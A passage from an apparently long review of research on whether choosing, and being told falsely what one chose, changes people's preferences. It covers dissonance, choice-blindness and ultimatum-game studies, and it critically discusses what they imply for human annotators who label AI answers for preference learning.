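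This is strong evidence against the idea that any act of choosing automatically makes people like the chosen thing more, but weaker evidence about difficult choices. A person who takes a 40% chance over a 35% chance of the same prize gives up nothing and has nothing to justify, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that the effect might occur only when a choice involves a trade-off. A lottery's odds and prizes are also stated, whereas it is much less clear how happy a week in Greece would make someone. An annotator who marks an answer down for a wrong date is making something like the lottery choice. The care-home comparison has no obvious winner and is closer to the choices in which researchers have found an effect.

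### How long a change lasts, and whether people must remember choosing

Experiments that end within minutes, as the lottery study did, can't show whether a change lasts.

PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports on a 2012 study by Sharot and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of similar holiday destinations, then rated them again straight away and three years later. Both times, they rated the destinations they had chosen as more desirable, but only if they had made the choice themselves instead of following a computer's instruction.

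Izuma and Murayama object that the control condition again relied on choices made after the second rating. In the follow-up, people made those choices three years after the first session, and we don't know whether the late choices revealed as much about taste as the early ones. If people's tastes drifted, the control would overestimate the artifact, because a choice made on the day of the last rating would match that rating better than a choice made three years earlier. If people chose more carelessly when they came back, the control would underestimate the artifact.

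Their other, more damaging objection is that Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference between the two conditions on the first day but none after three years. Without that later difference, the follow-up shows only that people still gave higher ratings to places they had once chosen, as we would expect if they had chosen places they already liked.

Whether people have to remember a choice for it to affect them is also unsettled. The study of amnesia patients can't answer this, because the artifact appears whether or not people remember their choices. Izuma and Murayama raise the same problem with later studies that asked healthy participants which choices they remembered, since these also used the uncorrected experiment. *Shaping Preferences Through Memory* starts from the idea that people strengthen a preference by recalling what went into the choice, so the effect should weaken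 as memory declines with age. But its 33 participants, aged 20 to 75, are too few to settle the matter. In the blind-choice experiment, participants saw about 40 pairs of destinations for a few seconds each before rating them again. Nobody asked them which of the starred destinations they remembered, so the rise may have come only from the ones they did.

An annotator who labels several hundred pairs will forget most of them. If the effect depends on remembering each choice, it should fade for nearly all the answers she has judged. She may still remember a general pattern, such as a tendency to prefer answers that leave the decision with the family, and that memory could affect how she judges new answers.

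### Essays against one's own opinion

Other experiments also support dissonance theory, including one in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some participants that they are free to refuse and tells others to write. According to the theory, participants who had no choice can blame the essay on the experimenter, but those who agreed freely can't, so they relieve their discomfort by moving closer to the view they argued for. Kenworthy and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis put the effect at d = 0.81, larger than for any of the other dissonance experiments it compared.

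Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They based it on a 1983 study that had ten people in each group and an implausibly large effect (d = 2.40). In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition at their own university. Some were reminded that they could refuse, and others were not. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other university policies. Everyone then rated the unpopular proposal from 1 to 9.

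Students who argued for the proposal rated it 2.60 on average if they had felt free to refuse and 2.66 if they had simply been told to write (d = −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.04). Students who wrote about something else rated it 2.14. Arguing for the proposal therefore made students slightly less hostile to it (d = 0.26), but feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference.

Critics have tried to explain the result by how free the students felt. On a nine-point scale, those without the reminder rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44, against 6.50 for those with it. Because 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, the "low-choice" students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a reanalysis of the same data, compared students by how free they reported feeling rather than by group, and found that the link between feeling free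 and attitude change depended on which kind of essay they had written.

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), written by members of the replication team, replies that this link is only a correlation. Students with strong opinions may both feel less free when arguing against them and be less likely to change them. The team also found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their low-choice participants had felt even freer. They don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, which one failed experiment couldn't do. But they list about a hundred earlier studies of this kind, most with fewer than 25 people per group and none preregistered.

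Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote about other policies, which fits dissonance better than the idea that they calmly inferred their attitudes from their own behaviour. But among students who had freely argued for the proposal, those who felt worst had the least favourable attitudes towards it afterwards. If they had changed their minds to relieve discomfort, we might have expected the opposite. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments.

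The replication doesn't test whether picking one print over another makes people like it more, so it doesn't change the pooled estimate of 0.40. But it weakens the case for dissonance as the explanation, because freedom to refuse was supposed to be essential. It also gives reason to be cautious about pooled estimates in general, since the one for the replicated experiment was twice as large as the one for free choice and came from similarly small studies.

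For annotation, the difference between students who argued for a position and those who wrote about something else may matter more than the null result, because annotators often have to explain their labels. Arguing for the position changed students' stated views whether or not they felt free to refuse. But they gave their ratings immediately after writing, so we can't tell how long the change lasted.

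### What might cause the change

If dissonance is responsible, annotators should change little, because they don't keep the chosen answer and lose nothing by rejecting the other. An annotator might have more to justify if the answers relate to a decision of her own, such as moving her father into a home. In Chen and Risen's results, early choosers showed more extra spread when they were certain to get the print, which may mean that stakes matter. But the samples were small enough that the difference between the two studies could easily be chance. The blind-choice participants had no stakes, since they wouldn't be sent to the destinations they chose. Sharot and colleagues suggest that committing to one of two equally liked options may be enough to cause dissonance. If so, any close comparison could affect an annotator.

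According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, people often work out what they like by looking at what they have done, as they would with a stranger. Choosing could therefore change preferences without causing discomfort. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who can't decide whether she likes a shampoo but remembers buying it before. She has forgotten that she was in a hurry or that the shampoo was on offer, so she concludes that she had a good reason and buys it again.

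An annotator could make the same mistake. Suppose her instructions tell her to favour answers that leave decisions to the user. Months later, she may remember choosing many such answers, forget that the instructions required it, and conclude that she prefers them. The work could then affect her even if she didn't care about the answers. But as long as she remembers the instructions, she can attribute her choices to them and has less reason to conclude anything about her own taste.

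The blind-choice result fits self-perception well, since participants believed they had expressed a preference when they pressed the button, but not when the computer chose. The lottery result also fits if people take the circumstances into account, because taking the better odds shows only that a person likes money.

People may also learn something true about themselves. An annotator who has never thought about whether frail parents should be able to refuse care may discover her view by working through twenty such cases. Her labels would change most at first and then settle, as with the film viewer whose taste was there all along. Such learning can't explain the blind-choice result, because those participants had nothing to examine when they pressed the button.

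Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, propose that people adjust their preferences to stay consistent with their past choices, and that the adjustment extends to things they have never judged. In their model, each option is a list of attributes, such as how cautious or how direct an answer is. A person has an ideal value p_j for each attribute j and gives it a weight w_j. The appeal of option i falls with its distance from that ideal:

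a_i = −γ √( Σ_j w_j (o_ij − p_j)² )

Here o_ij is the option's value on attribute j, and γ sets how strongly distance matters. The Bradley–Terry formula, with appeal in place of reward, gives the probability of choosing one option over another.

After each choice, the model slightly shifts the ideal values and the weights to raise the log-likelihood of that choice. Developers maximise the same quantity when they fit a reward model to labels. If Hornsby and Love are right, an annotator's preferences change in a similar way to fit the labels she has already given.

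The size of each shift depends partly on 1 minus the probability of the choice. Other things being equal, a choice with a 50% probability has about four times the effect of one with an 88% probability. Like dissonance theory, the model predicts that close comparisons shift preferences most, but it doesn't require any discomfort.

Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 choices between two kinds of option that differed on only one attribute. The simulated person began with no preference. A few early choices happened to favour one kind, which made later choices of that kind more likely, until the person strongly preferred it. Hornsby and Love expect real people to end up with less extreme preferences, because real options overlap more and circumstances lead people to try other things.

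They then tested the model on people. In one experiment, about a thousand online workers each designed a toy robot by choosing between features, and met a second robot made from the features they had rejected. Both robots then turned round to reveal patterns that the computer had assigned at random. Participants ranked the pattern found only on their own robot highest, then a pattern that both robots shared, and last the pattern found only on the other robot. Their liking for their own robot had apparently spread to a pattern they had never chosen. However, the second robot frowned, and participants learned that it disliked their design and then had to comfort their own robot. Part of the result could therefore come from dislike of the second robot's behaviour.

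The other experiment comes closer to measuring values. Hornsby and Love asked 953 Americans to vote for one of two invented politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether he liked cats or dogs. The politicians then revealed opposing positions on abortion, immigration or trade, which the computer had also assigned at random. Participants marked their own view on a slider from 1 to 100, where higher numbers meant more agreement with the right-wing position. The median was 56 when the candidate they had voted for held the right-wing position and 39 when he held the left-wing one. Among people who felt closer to the Republicans, the medians were 82 and 49.5. Among those closer to the Democrats, they were 40 and 31.5, a smaller difference that was not quite statistically significant.

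A choice about cats seems to have affected participants' answers about abortion, a new subject on which many people have firm views. But when they answered, both candidates were still on the screen, with a tick beside the one they had voted for, and they were asked how far they agreed with "your candidate". Hornsby and Love did not ask again without the candidate, so participants may have changed their answers without changing their views. The study also had no group that was assigned a candidate without voting, so loyalty to a candidate might have had the same effect even if participants had not chosen one.

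Of these explanations, coherence would have the most serious consequences for preference learning. An annotator who picks the more cautious answer in several close comparisons would come to like caution more, including on subjects she hasn't yet seen. Her preferences would change most on whatever trait most clearly separates the answers she picks from those she rejects, and her next labels would strengthen the change.

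### From posters to paid judgements

Most of the evidence for an effect comes from people choosing things they might want for themselves. Chen and Risen's students picked a print for their own wall, and Sharot and colleagues' participants imagined their own holidays. An annotator judges text that somebody else asked for, and often has to set her own taste aside. If her guidelines reward short answers, she can prefer the long one and still label the short one as better. Her label then records which answer fits the guidelines, and it isn't obvious that her own preference would shift to match it.

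Pay also gives an annotator a reason for her labels. On a self-perception account, someone who picks a print for herself can explain the choice only by her taste, while an annotator can explain a label by her instructions, her reviewer or the need to finish the batch. Participants in the robot, voting and lottery experiments were also paid, but their pay depended on taking part or on a random draw, and no reviewer could reject their judgements.

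Other differences could make annotation change preferences more than a laboratory choice does. The students in Chen and Risen's second study made a single choice between prints they had ranked, whereas an annotator may make hundreds of choices that favour the same qualities, and write a justification for each. We can't find the combined effect by multiplying d = 0.40 by the number of labels, because that figure describes changes in liking for the items people chose between, and the changes from separate choices could build up, level off or cancel out. If an annotator picks the cautious answer in one comparison and the direct one in the next, even the coherence model predicts that her preferences will end up roughly where they started. It predicts a steady change only if her choices keep favouring the same side, as they might when a guideline consistently rewards caution.

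## What happens when people are told they chose something they did not

Self-perception theory holds that people work out what they like partly from what they have chosen. If so, someone who is wrong about her own choice should come to like what she mistakenly thinks she chose. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have tested this with a card trick. In their first experiment, published in 2005, they showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they then handed over the other photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants objected on the spot to only 13% of these swaps, and otherwise usually explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this **choice blindness**, the failure to notice that the option presented as one's choice is not the one chosen. Strandberg (2020) reports in *The malleability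 of political attitudes* that almost everyone in that experiment said, before hearing about the trick, that they would notice such a swap.

### A choice assigned by chance

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether a swap also affects what people like afterwards. They showed 40 people, mostly students, fifteen pairs of female faces for four seconds each. The experimenter then laid the two cards face down, and the participant pointed at the one they preferred. For six of the pairs, the experimenter slid a card across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain their choice. In three of these six, a hidden second card replaced the chosen one, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected. They rated the face in their hand from 1 to 10, then rated the other. After all fifteen pairs, they chose between the same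 pairs again, with no swaps. Finally, they rated every face by itself, in random order.

Participants noticed about a third of the 120 swaps. They caught 11% at once and 9% when they saw the card they had really chosen. For another 13%, they said only at the end that something had seemed strange.

| | Normal trials | All swapped trials | Swaps noticed | Swaps not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same face chosen again | 93.3% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 43.8% |
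| Lead of the originally chosen face, first ratings | 1.49 | −0.35 | −0.04 | −0.5 |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, final separate ratings | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

In a free-choice experiment, sorting items by people's choices also sorts them by how much people already liked them. When the experimenter swaps faces at random, chance decides which face a person believes they chose. Suppose that 100 people see the same pair of faces and 70 pick the one on the left. The experimenter then gives a random half of those 70, and a random half of the other 30, the face they did not pick. Now 50 people hold each face, and each group contains 35 people who picked the left face and 15 who picked the right. Because the groups have the same mix of tastes, they should later like the left face equally if a false belief about one's choice has no effect.

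Johansson and colleagues regrouped their results by which face people had received as their choice. In the final ratings, the left face was rated 0.9 points higher than the right when people had received the left, and 0.1 points lower when they had received the right (d = 0.73). The analysis treated the 240 trials as if they came from 240 different people, but each of the 40 participants contributed six. The reported p-values therefore overstate how certain the evidence is, though the difference is large.

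The comparison between normal and swapped trials in the table is fair for the same reason. Sorting by the original choice favours the originally chosen face equally in both columns, so it can't explain the drop from 93.3% to 56.6%. The last two columns can't be compared as fairly, because participants sorted themselves into them. Someone with a strong preference is more likely to notice the swap and more likely to choose the same face again. Part of the 43.8% may therefore come from people who had little preference to begin with.

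Most of the change that remained in the final ratings came from the rejected face, which averaged 5.2 after a swap and 4.6 without one. The originally chosen face's rating fell by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The blind-choice experiment with holiday destinations had a similar result.

### Longer looks and the order of ratings

People also look longer at a photograph when they hold it, and they tend to like what they have seen more of. In a second experiment, with 40 other people and no ratings, Johansson and colleagues put half of the participants through the card trick. These people chose the face they had first picked again in 83% of normal trials and 62% of swapped ones. The other half were openly given one of the two cards and looked at it for ten seconds. They chose their first pick again 88% of the time if they had looked at that face, and 78% if they had looked at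 the other.

Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism, since 62% is significantly lower than 78%. But the card-trick group was also less consistent in normal trials, so it is fairer to compare the two drops, which were 22 points and 10 points. With only 60 trials per percentage, the difference between those drops could easily be due to chance, so longer exposure could explain part of the effect.

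Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, raised another doubt about the first experiment, in which participants always began by rating the face in their hand. Those early ratings could have influenced the later ones. The second experiment partly addresses this, because participants rated nothing and still switched more often after a swap.

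Taya and colleagues avoided the problem by moving all the ratings to the end. They had 32 people in Singapore choose between 20 pairs of faces. In ten trials, participants only chose. In five, they also typed an explanation while looking at the face they had picked. In the other five, the faces were swapped, so they typed an explanation while looking at the face they had rejected. About six minutes later, on average, they rated each face separately. The 25 people who also completed a follow-up rated the face they had originally chosen higher than the other by 0.68 standard deviations after only choosing, 0.91 after explaining their true choice, and 0.38 after a swap. How long participants had looked at a face was unrelated to these differences, which makes exposure a less likely explanation.

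Johansson and colleagues point out that their d of 0.73 is much larger than Izuma and Murayama's pooled estimate of 0.26 for free choice. But the swap experiment compares people who believe they chose one face with people who believe they chose the other, whereas a free-choice experiment compares people who have chosen with people who have not. In Taya and colleagues' results, the plain choice lies roughly midway between the explained true choice and the swap, which suggests halving 0.73 before comparing it with free-choice estimates. Half of 0.73 is about 0.37, close to the 0.40 from the larger set of corrected studies. The match is only rough, because the standard deviations behind the two figures measure different things.

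### Faces after two weeks, politics after one

The change in liking for faces did not last. When Taya and colleagues' participants rated the faces again online, 16 days later on average, they rated the chosen face above the other by 0.54 after a plain choice, 0.58 after an explained one and 0.55 after a swap. The effect had clearly shrunk, but the sample was small, and judging by the standard errors, an effect half as large as the one on the first day could have gone undetected.

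Political attitudes stayed changed for at least a week after people were shown altered versions of their own answers. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people on the Lund campus to rate twelve statements about current Swedish politics on a tablet, such as a proposal to put schools back under state control. Participants marked how far they agreed on a line from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, but the software had moved two of the marks across the midline, so that someone who had agreed now appeared to disagree. Half of the participants only read out the statement and said where their mark was, while the other half also explained their view. Participants could change any mark that looked wrong, and they did so for about half of the altered answers.

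A few minutes later, and again after about a week, participants responded to the same statements on paper, mixed with new ones. Nobody showed them the altered marks again.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 140 | 232 |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 48% | 50% |
| Extra shift of all altered answers, minutes later | 12.8 points | 12.1 points |
| Extra shift of all altered answers, a week later | 4.6 points | 7.3 points |
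| Altered answers across the midline, a week later | 26% | 27% |
| Unaltered answers across the midline, a week later | 12% | 17% |

The shifts are towards the false mark, measured against unaltered answers. The one-week shifts are sums of the regression coefficients, and the percentages for altered answers cover both people who corrected the mark and people who let it stand.

Strandberg and colleagues emphasise the larger shifts among people who accepted a false mark. After a week, these people's attitudes were still about 10 points from the original if they had only acknowledged the mark, and about 20 if they had also explained it. They compare this with a well-known canvassing study in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation moved attitudes towards transgender people by about 10 points. But people who accepted a false mark had been less confident of their original answer than those who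 corrected it (56 versus 70 out of 100 in the first experiment, and 58 versus 77 in the second), and unsure people may drift more in a week whatever anyone shows them. Counting every altered answer avoids this problem and gives a shift of 5 to 7 points, which is still notable a week after one brief false report.

Some of the change remained a week later, after its cause was gone, so the experiment meets the first two conditions for a changed preference. It doesn't establish that a value changed, because Strandberg and colleagues measured the change only on the statements whose marks they had moved. Someone who shifted on state control of schools may have kept all her other views about education. The researchers leave values to future work, and suggest testing whether people become more altruistic if they adopt and defend a false belief about how altruistic they are.

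Memory may also explain some of the result. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, had 37 students choose between 36 pairs of faces, and swapped eight of the choices. After 15 minutes of other work, the students saw one face from each pair beside a new one, and said which they had seen before and whether they had chosen it. They recognised faces about equally well whether they had noticed the swap (93%) or not (89%), so they had taken in the faces even when they missed the swap. But they were right about whether they had chosen the face in only 62% of swapped trials, compared with 78% of normal ones. After swaps they hadn't noticed, they were right 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

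A participant in the political study may likewise have remembered the false mark as her own and repeated it to be consistent. Strandberg and colleagues similarly suggest that people reconcile their memories of the original answer and the false one and end up somewhere between the two. This could be how attitudes change, but a person could also give the remembered answer without changing her mind about schools. Memory might help explain why the effect on faces faded, too, since it is easier to remember favouring a policy than which of two unfamiliar faces one preferred two weeks ago.

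### Noticing without saying so

Johansson and colleagues think it unlikely that participants noticed the swaps, kept quiet out of politeness, and then adjusted their later answers to match what they guessed the experimenter wanted. In their earlier studies, people's explanations for choosing a swapped face were as specific, emotional and certain as those for a face they had really chosen. People's pupils also widened more when they reported a swap than when they did not report one, which suggests that they weren't hiding the same surprise when they said nothing.

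Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this more directly and reached the opposite conclusion. In two experiments on a computer, 41 people chose between colour photographs and 23 chose between black-and-white faces, with eight swaps per person. Participants objected to 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the trick, showed participants all the pairs and asked which had been swapped.

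Participants later identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had let pass. Some said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at correct ones, even when participants said nothing.

The two experiments behind this total had very different results. Participants identified 115 of the 138 unreported swaps with photographs, but only 20 of the 68 with faces. More than a third of the face pairs they picked out had not been swapped, so some of the 20 were probably lucky guesses. They may also have noticed more of the face swaps at the time and then forgotten, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have just heard about the trick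 may reconstruct which pictures they must have chosen. Their results are strong evidence that people can notice a swap without reporting it, but they don't show how many people in the original card experiments noticed.

Whether people noticed the swap without saying so matters less for the question of whether preferences changed. The choices to swap were picked at random, so the swap caused the average difference in later ratings and choices whether or not people noticed it. Silent noticing does cast doubt on the explanation that people infer their taste from a false belief about their choice, because someone who knows that she picked the other face has no such belief. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people who were unsure looked at the alternative, decided that it would do just as well and changed their minds. That would still be a change in preference. Politeness could produce the same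 results without any change in preference, but it explains answers given a few minutes later better than answers given on paper after a week.

The participants evidently had real preferences, which were stable when nobody interfered with them. In response to the objection that they had none, Johansson and colleagues point out that the faces in each pair differed in attractiveness and that people chose the same face again in 93% of normal trials. In the political study, unaltered answers moved by only a point or so within the session.

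The sceptic is right, though, that weaker attitudes are easier to alter. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people answered a political survey and corrected 58% of the altered answers. They were more likely to correct an answer if the original had been extreme. How central the issue was to them, how committed they felt and how much they knew about politics made no detectable difference. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps. An annotator would therefore probably notice if her screen wrongly showed that she had preferred an answer full of insults. She might not notice a swap between the two care-home answers if she had hesitated between them.

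### The same trick with AI answers

The human experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026) applies the method to annotation. Fifty online workers each selected the better answer in 20 pairs of short AI answers. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to justify the choice in writing. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the answer the worker had rejected.

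The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. The paper treats the other 91% of swaps as undetected, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as detection. Two AI models classified the justifications, and they counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly said that this was not the answer they had selected, not if the worker only criticised the answer on the page.

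A second classification, based on which answer each justification described, gives a different impression. In 42 cases (21%), the justification drew on the answer the worker had rejected. One worker had picked a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When then shown a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, the worker praised that reply as specific and accurate. In 71 cases (36%), the justification was too vague to link to either answer. In 69 cases (35%), it described the answer the worker had chosen, though that answer was no longer on the page.

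Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as a report of the swap if it clearly referred to the original choice. By their rule, the detection rate in this experiment could be as high as 44%. Some of the 69 workers may have written their justifications from memory without reading the page, and others may have seen the mistake and worked around it. Nine workers who had objected to none of the swaps described them in a questionnaire at the end, which suggests that at least some had noticed and kept quiet. The page also had no button for correcting the choice, unlike the tablet on which people corrected about half of the altered political answers.

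The workers may not have had strong views about these answers either. They agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Either many of the pairs were close or many of the workers were not reading carefully, and a swap is easy to miss in both cases.

*Aligning to Illusions* concludes that choice blindness changes preferences and that the same mechanism operates in RLHF. Its evidence that preferences change comes from the earlier studies of faces and politics. Its own experiment can't show that preferences changed, because the workers never judged the same pairs again, or related ones after a swap. The paper lists whether preferences are stable on retesting as a question for later research.

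The swap also came too late to affect the label. Each worker had already read both answers and made their own selection, so only the justification concerned the wrong answer. The paper argues that workers who notice a swap but don't object produce the same corrupted training signal as workers who miss it. That would be true if the system recorded the displayed answer as the label, or if developers trained a model on the justifications. But ordinary preference learning uses the original selection, which the swap didn't change. The paper's separate experiments on AI judges and on reward models trained with deliberately flipped labels don't show that swaps corrupt human preference data, because the human experiment gives no rate at which annotators' labels flip.

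The experiment therefore shows that annotators are poor at noticing, or at least at reporting, that an interface has misstated their choice. Testing whether their preferences changed would require them to compare the same pairs again some weeks later, with both answers on the screen, and then to compare new pairs that differ in the same way. Because the swapped pairs were chosen at random, the selection artifact could not explain any difference between swapped and normal pairs.

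### Where annotation resembles a swap

Annotation software can fail in ways that affect paid annotators much as a card trick would. If a platform shuffles the positions of two answers and then loses track of which was which, its review page may display the rejected answer as the annotator's choice. A form may also open with an answer already filled in, either left over from an earlier session or set by default. An annotator who leaves it alone may later remember it as her own judgement. This case is less like a card trick, because she can see both answers and may know that she didn't fill in the form.

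An error in recorded preferences can change an annotator's own preferences only if someone shows her the wrong result as hers. *Aligning to Illusions* mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, that developers found only by inspecting the data by hand months after release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. A bug like this can seriously damage a reward model without giving annotators any false feedback.

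Ordinary inconsistency may be a more common cause than software failure. Johansson and colleagues point out that someone who prefers A may pick B through random variation, and may then infer that she likes B. An annotator who makes such a slip, then sees B marked as her choice and has to defend it, is in much the same position as a participant given the wrong photograph.

Asking people for written reasons could help them notice when an answer they are shown is not the one they gave. In two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who had to explain their answers corrected 53% and 56% of the false marks, compared with 44% and 46% for people who only had to acknowledge their answers. But the difference was not statistically reliable in either experiment once the researchers accounted for how strongly and confidently people held their views.

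People who don't notice that their answer was altered may move further towards the false answer if they defend it. Among people who accepted a false mark, those who gave reasons shifted about 10 points more within minutes than those who did not, in both experiments. Strandberg and colleagues count this among their main findings, but it is open to a version of Chen and Risen's criticism. Explaining seems to have led more people to correct the mark, so those who explained and still accepted it may have held weaker views to begin with, and weaker views could have moved further anyway. Among all altered answers, corrected or not, giving reasons added only about 3 points, which could be chance. The time people spent explaining a false mark they had accepted was also unrelated to how far they shifted.

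Most of an annotator's explanations will be about choices she really made. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, explaining a true choice increased the chosen face's lead from 0.68 to 0.91, although participants were also looking at that face again as they typed. The increase was gone at the follow-up. No participant in these experiments had to explain more than sixteen choices, so the results don't show what happens to someone who defends the same kind of answer every working day for months.

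The mistakes themselves are easier to deal with. In the experiment with AI answers, workers saw only one answer while they wrote and could not change their selection. A platform could keep both answers on the screen and let annotators revise the label as they explain it. *Aligning to Illusions* also suggests that annotators state their criteria before they choose, so that they give reasons before they have a label to defend.

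## Repeated rating and annotators' views over time

After six months on a project, an annotator may label answers differently even if her values haven't changed. With practice, she reads faster and makes fewer mistakes. When she is tired late in a shift, she picks whichever answer looks tidier. She learns what the guidelines mean by "respectful" when reviewers send her work back. She may start to follow the AI suggestions on her screen. She may also work out, one case at a time, what she thinks a good answer to a worried son should contain. Any of these could shift her labels in the same direction as a change in her values would.

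Researchers could separate most of these causes. Rest should undo fatigue. Practice should make her labels more consistent, but would not obviously move them toward one side of the care-home question. If she has only learned the guidelines, she may give the project one answer and her brother another. Clearer standards are harder to tell from changed values, because both last and affect how she judges new cases. They differ in whether she would have agreed with the new standard on her first day, which a researcher can find out only by asking her then.

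### Decisions that train an AI

The closest direct evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, yet people often refuse offers of less than about 30%. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five studies in which some participants learned that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals. These participants were more likely to refuse unfair offers than those who heard nothing about training. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

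Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, describe two experiments of this kind. Participants accepted or refused 24 proposals for splitting $10, each offering them between $1 and $6. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from another person. People in the training group also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from the offer. The computer picked one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it, so refusing a $3 offer put 15 cents at risk.

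In the first experiment, the training group expected to face the AI in a later session with larger bonuses. They refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group (p = .01; d of about 0.36, calculated from the test result and group sizes). This could be self-interest, since a fairer AI would pay them more next time. In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told some participants that only other people would face the AI. These participants also refused more unfair offers than the control group (d of about 0.7), and did so about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may still have hoped strangers would return the favour by training a fair AI for them.

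In the 2024 studies, participants could play again, this time knowing that their decisions would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time still behaved differently, so the effect outlasted the training. But they were playing the same game, and Treiman and colleagues describe the new behaviour as a habit. Someone used to refusing $2 may keep refusing it without caring more about fairness than before. To detect a changed value, the researchers would have needed another measure, such as letting people divide money themselves or asking them about fair pay. The researchers also didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested in the university's account that the experiment may simply have brought out an existing tendency to refuse unfair offers.

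In the earlier experiments, the AI was learning to make offers. In the follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), it was learning to respond to them, and either the participants or other people would make it offers in a later session. A participant who expected to make those later offers and wanted to earn the most money should now accept every unfair offer, because she would get money immediately and teach the AI to accept bad deals from her later. But in three experiments, participants refused unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. However, someone who deliberated and decided that fairness was worth a few cents would also have refused.

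Knowing that their choices will train an AI may not be enough to change people's behaviour. In the first experiment of *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could decide whether to let their choices train an AI and whether to read how it would use them. Most agreed to the training but skipped the details, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the details refused more unfair offers. But as in the free-choice experiment, participants chose their own group, and people who choose to read such details may be people who would refuse unfair offers anyway. In a second experiment, short and long explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

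A paid annotator knows that her labels will train an AI, and she has usually read instructions about what it should learn, so she is likely to judge differently from how she would act in private. This doesn't make her labels wrong, because developers want to know how an assistant should answer the worried son, and people may reasonably hold an assistant to a stricter standard than they hold themselves. Developers would be misled only if they treated the labels as a record of what people choose when no AI is learning from their choices. The bargaining studies suggest that she might also apply the stricter standard outside work, at least in situations that closely resemble it.

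### How much answers vary without a known cause

An annotator who picks A in March and B in September may have changed their answer for reasons unrelated to six months of annotation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question over two weeks. They asked online participants which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, and the software swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the facts to make the repeats harder to recognise.

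In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Across all sessions, participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times that a person gave their more frequent answer, so it can range from 50% to 100%. Stability averaged 86% for this pair and was at least 99% for the three pairs with an obvious winner.

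These figures come from the larger of two studies, in which 52 people answered at least half the questions. Only five of them gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. We estimate from the averages and standard deviations for the three difficult pairs that two of a person's answers to the same pair would differ about one time in five.

After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks don't explain the changed answers. Haste doesn't explain them either, since participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer to the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They changed their answers most when the two patients seemed to have nearly equal claims by their own standards. The Bradley–Terry formula would predict this for someone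 whose preferences never change, since a small gap in scores makes either choice likely. But Boerstler and colleagues didn't manipulate any of these factors, and they don't claim to have found the cause.

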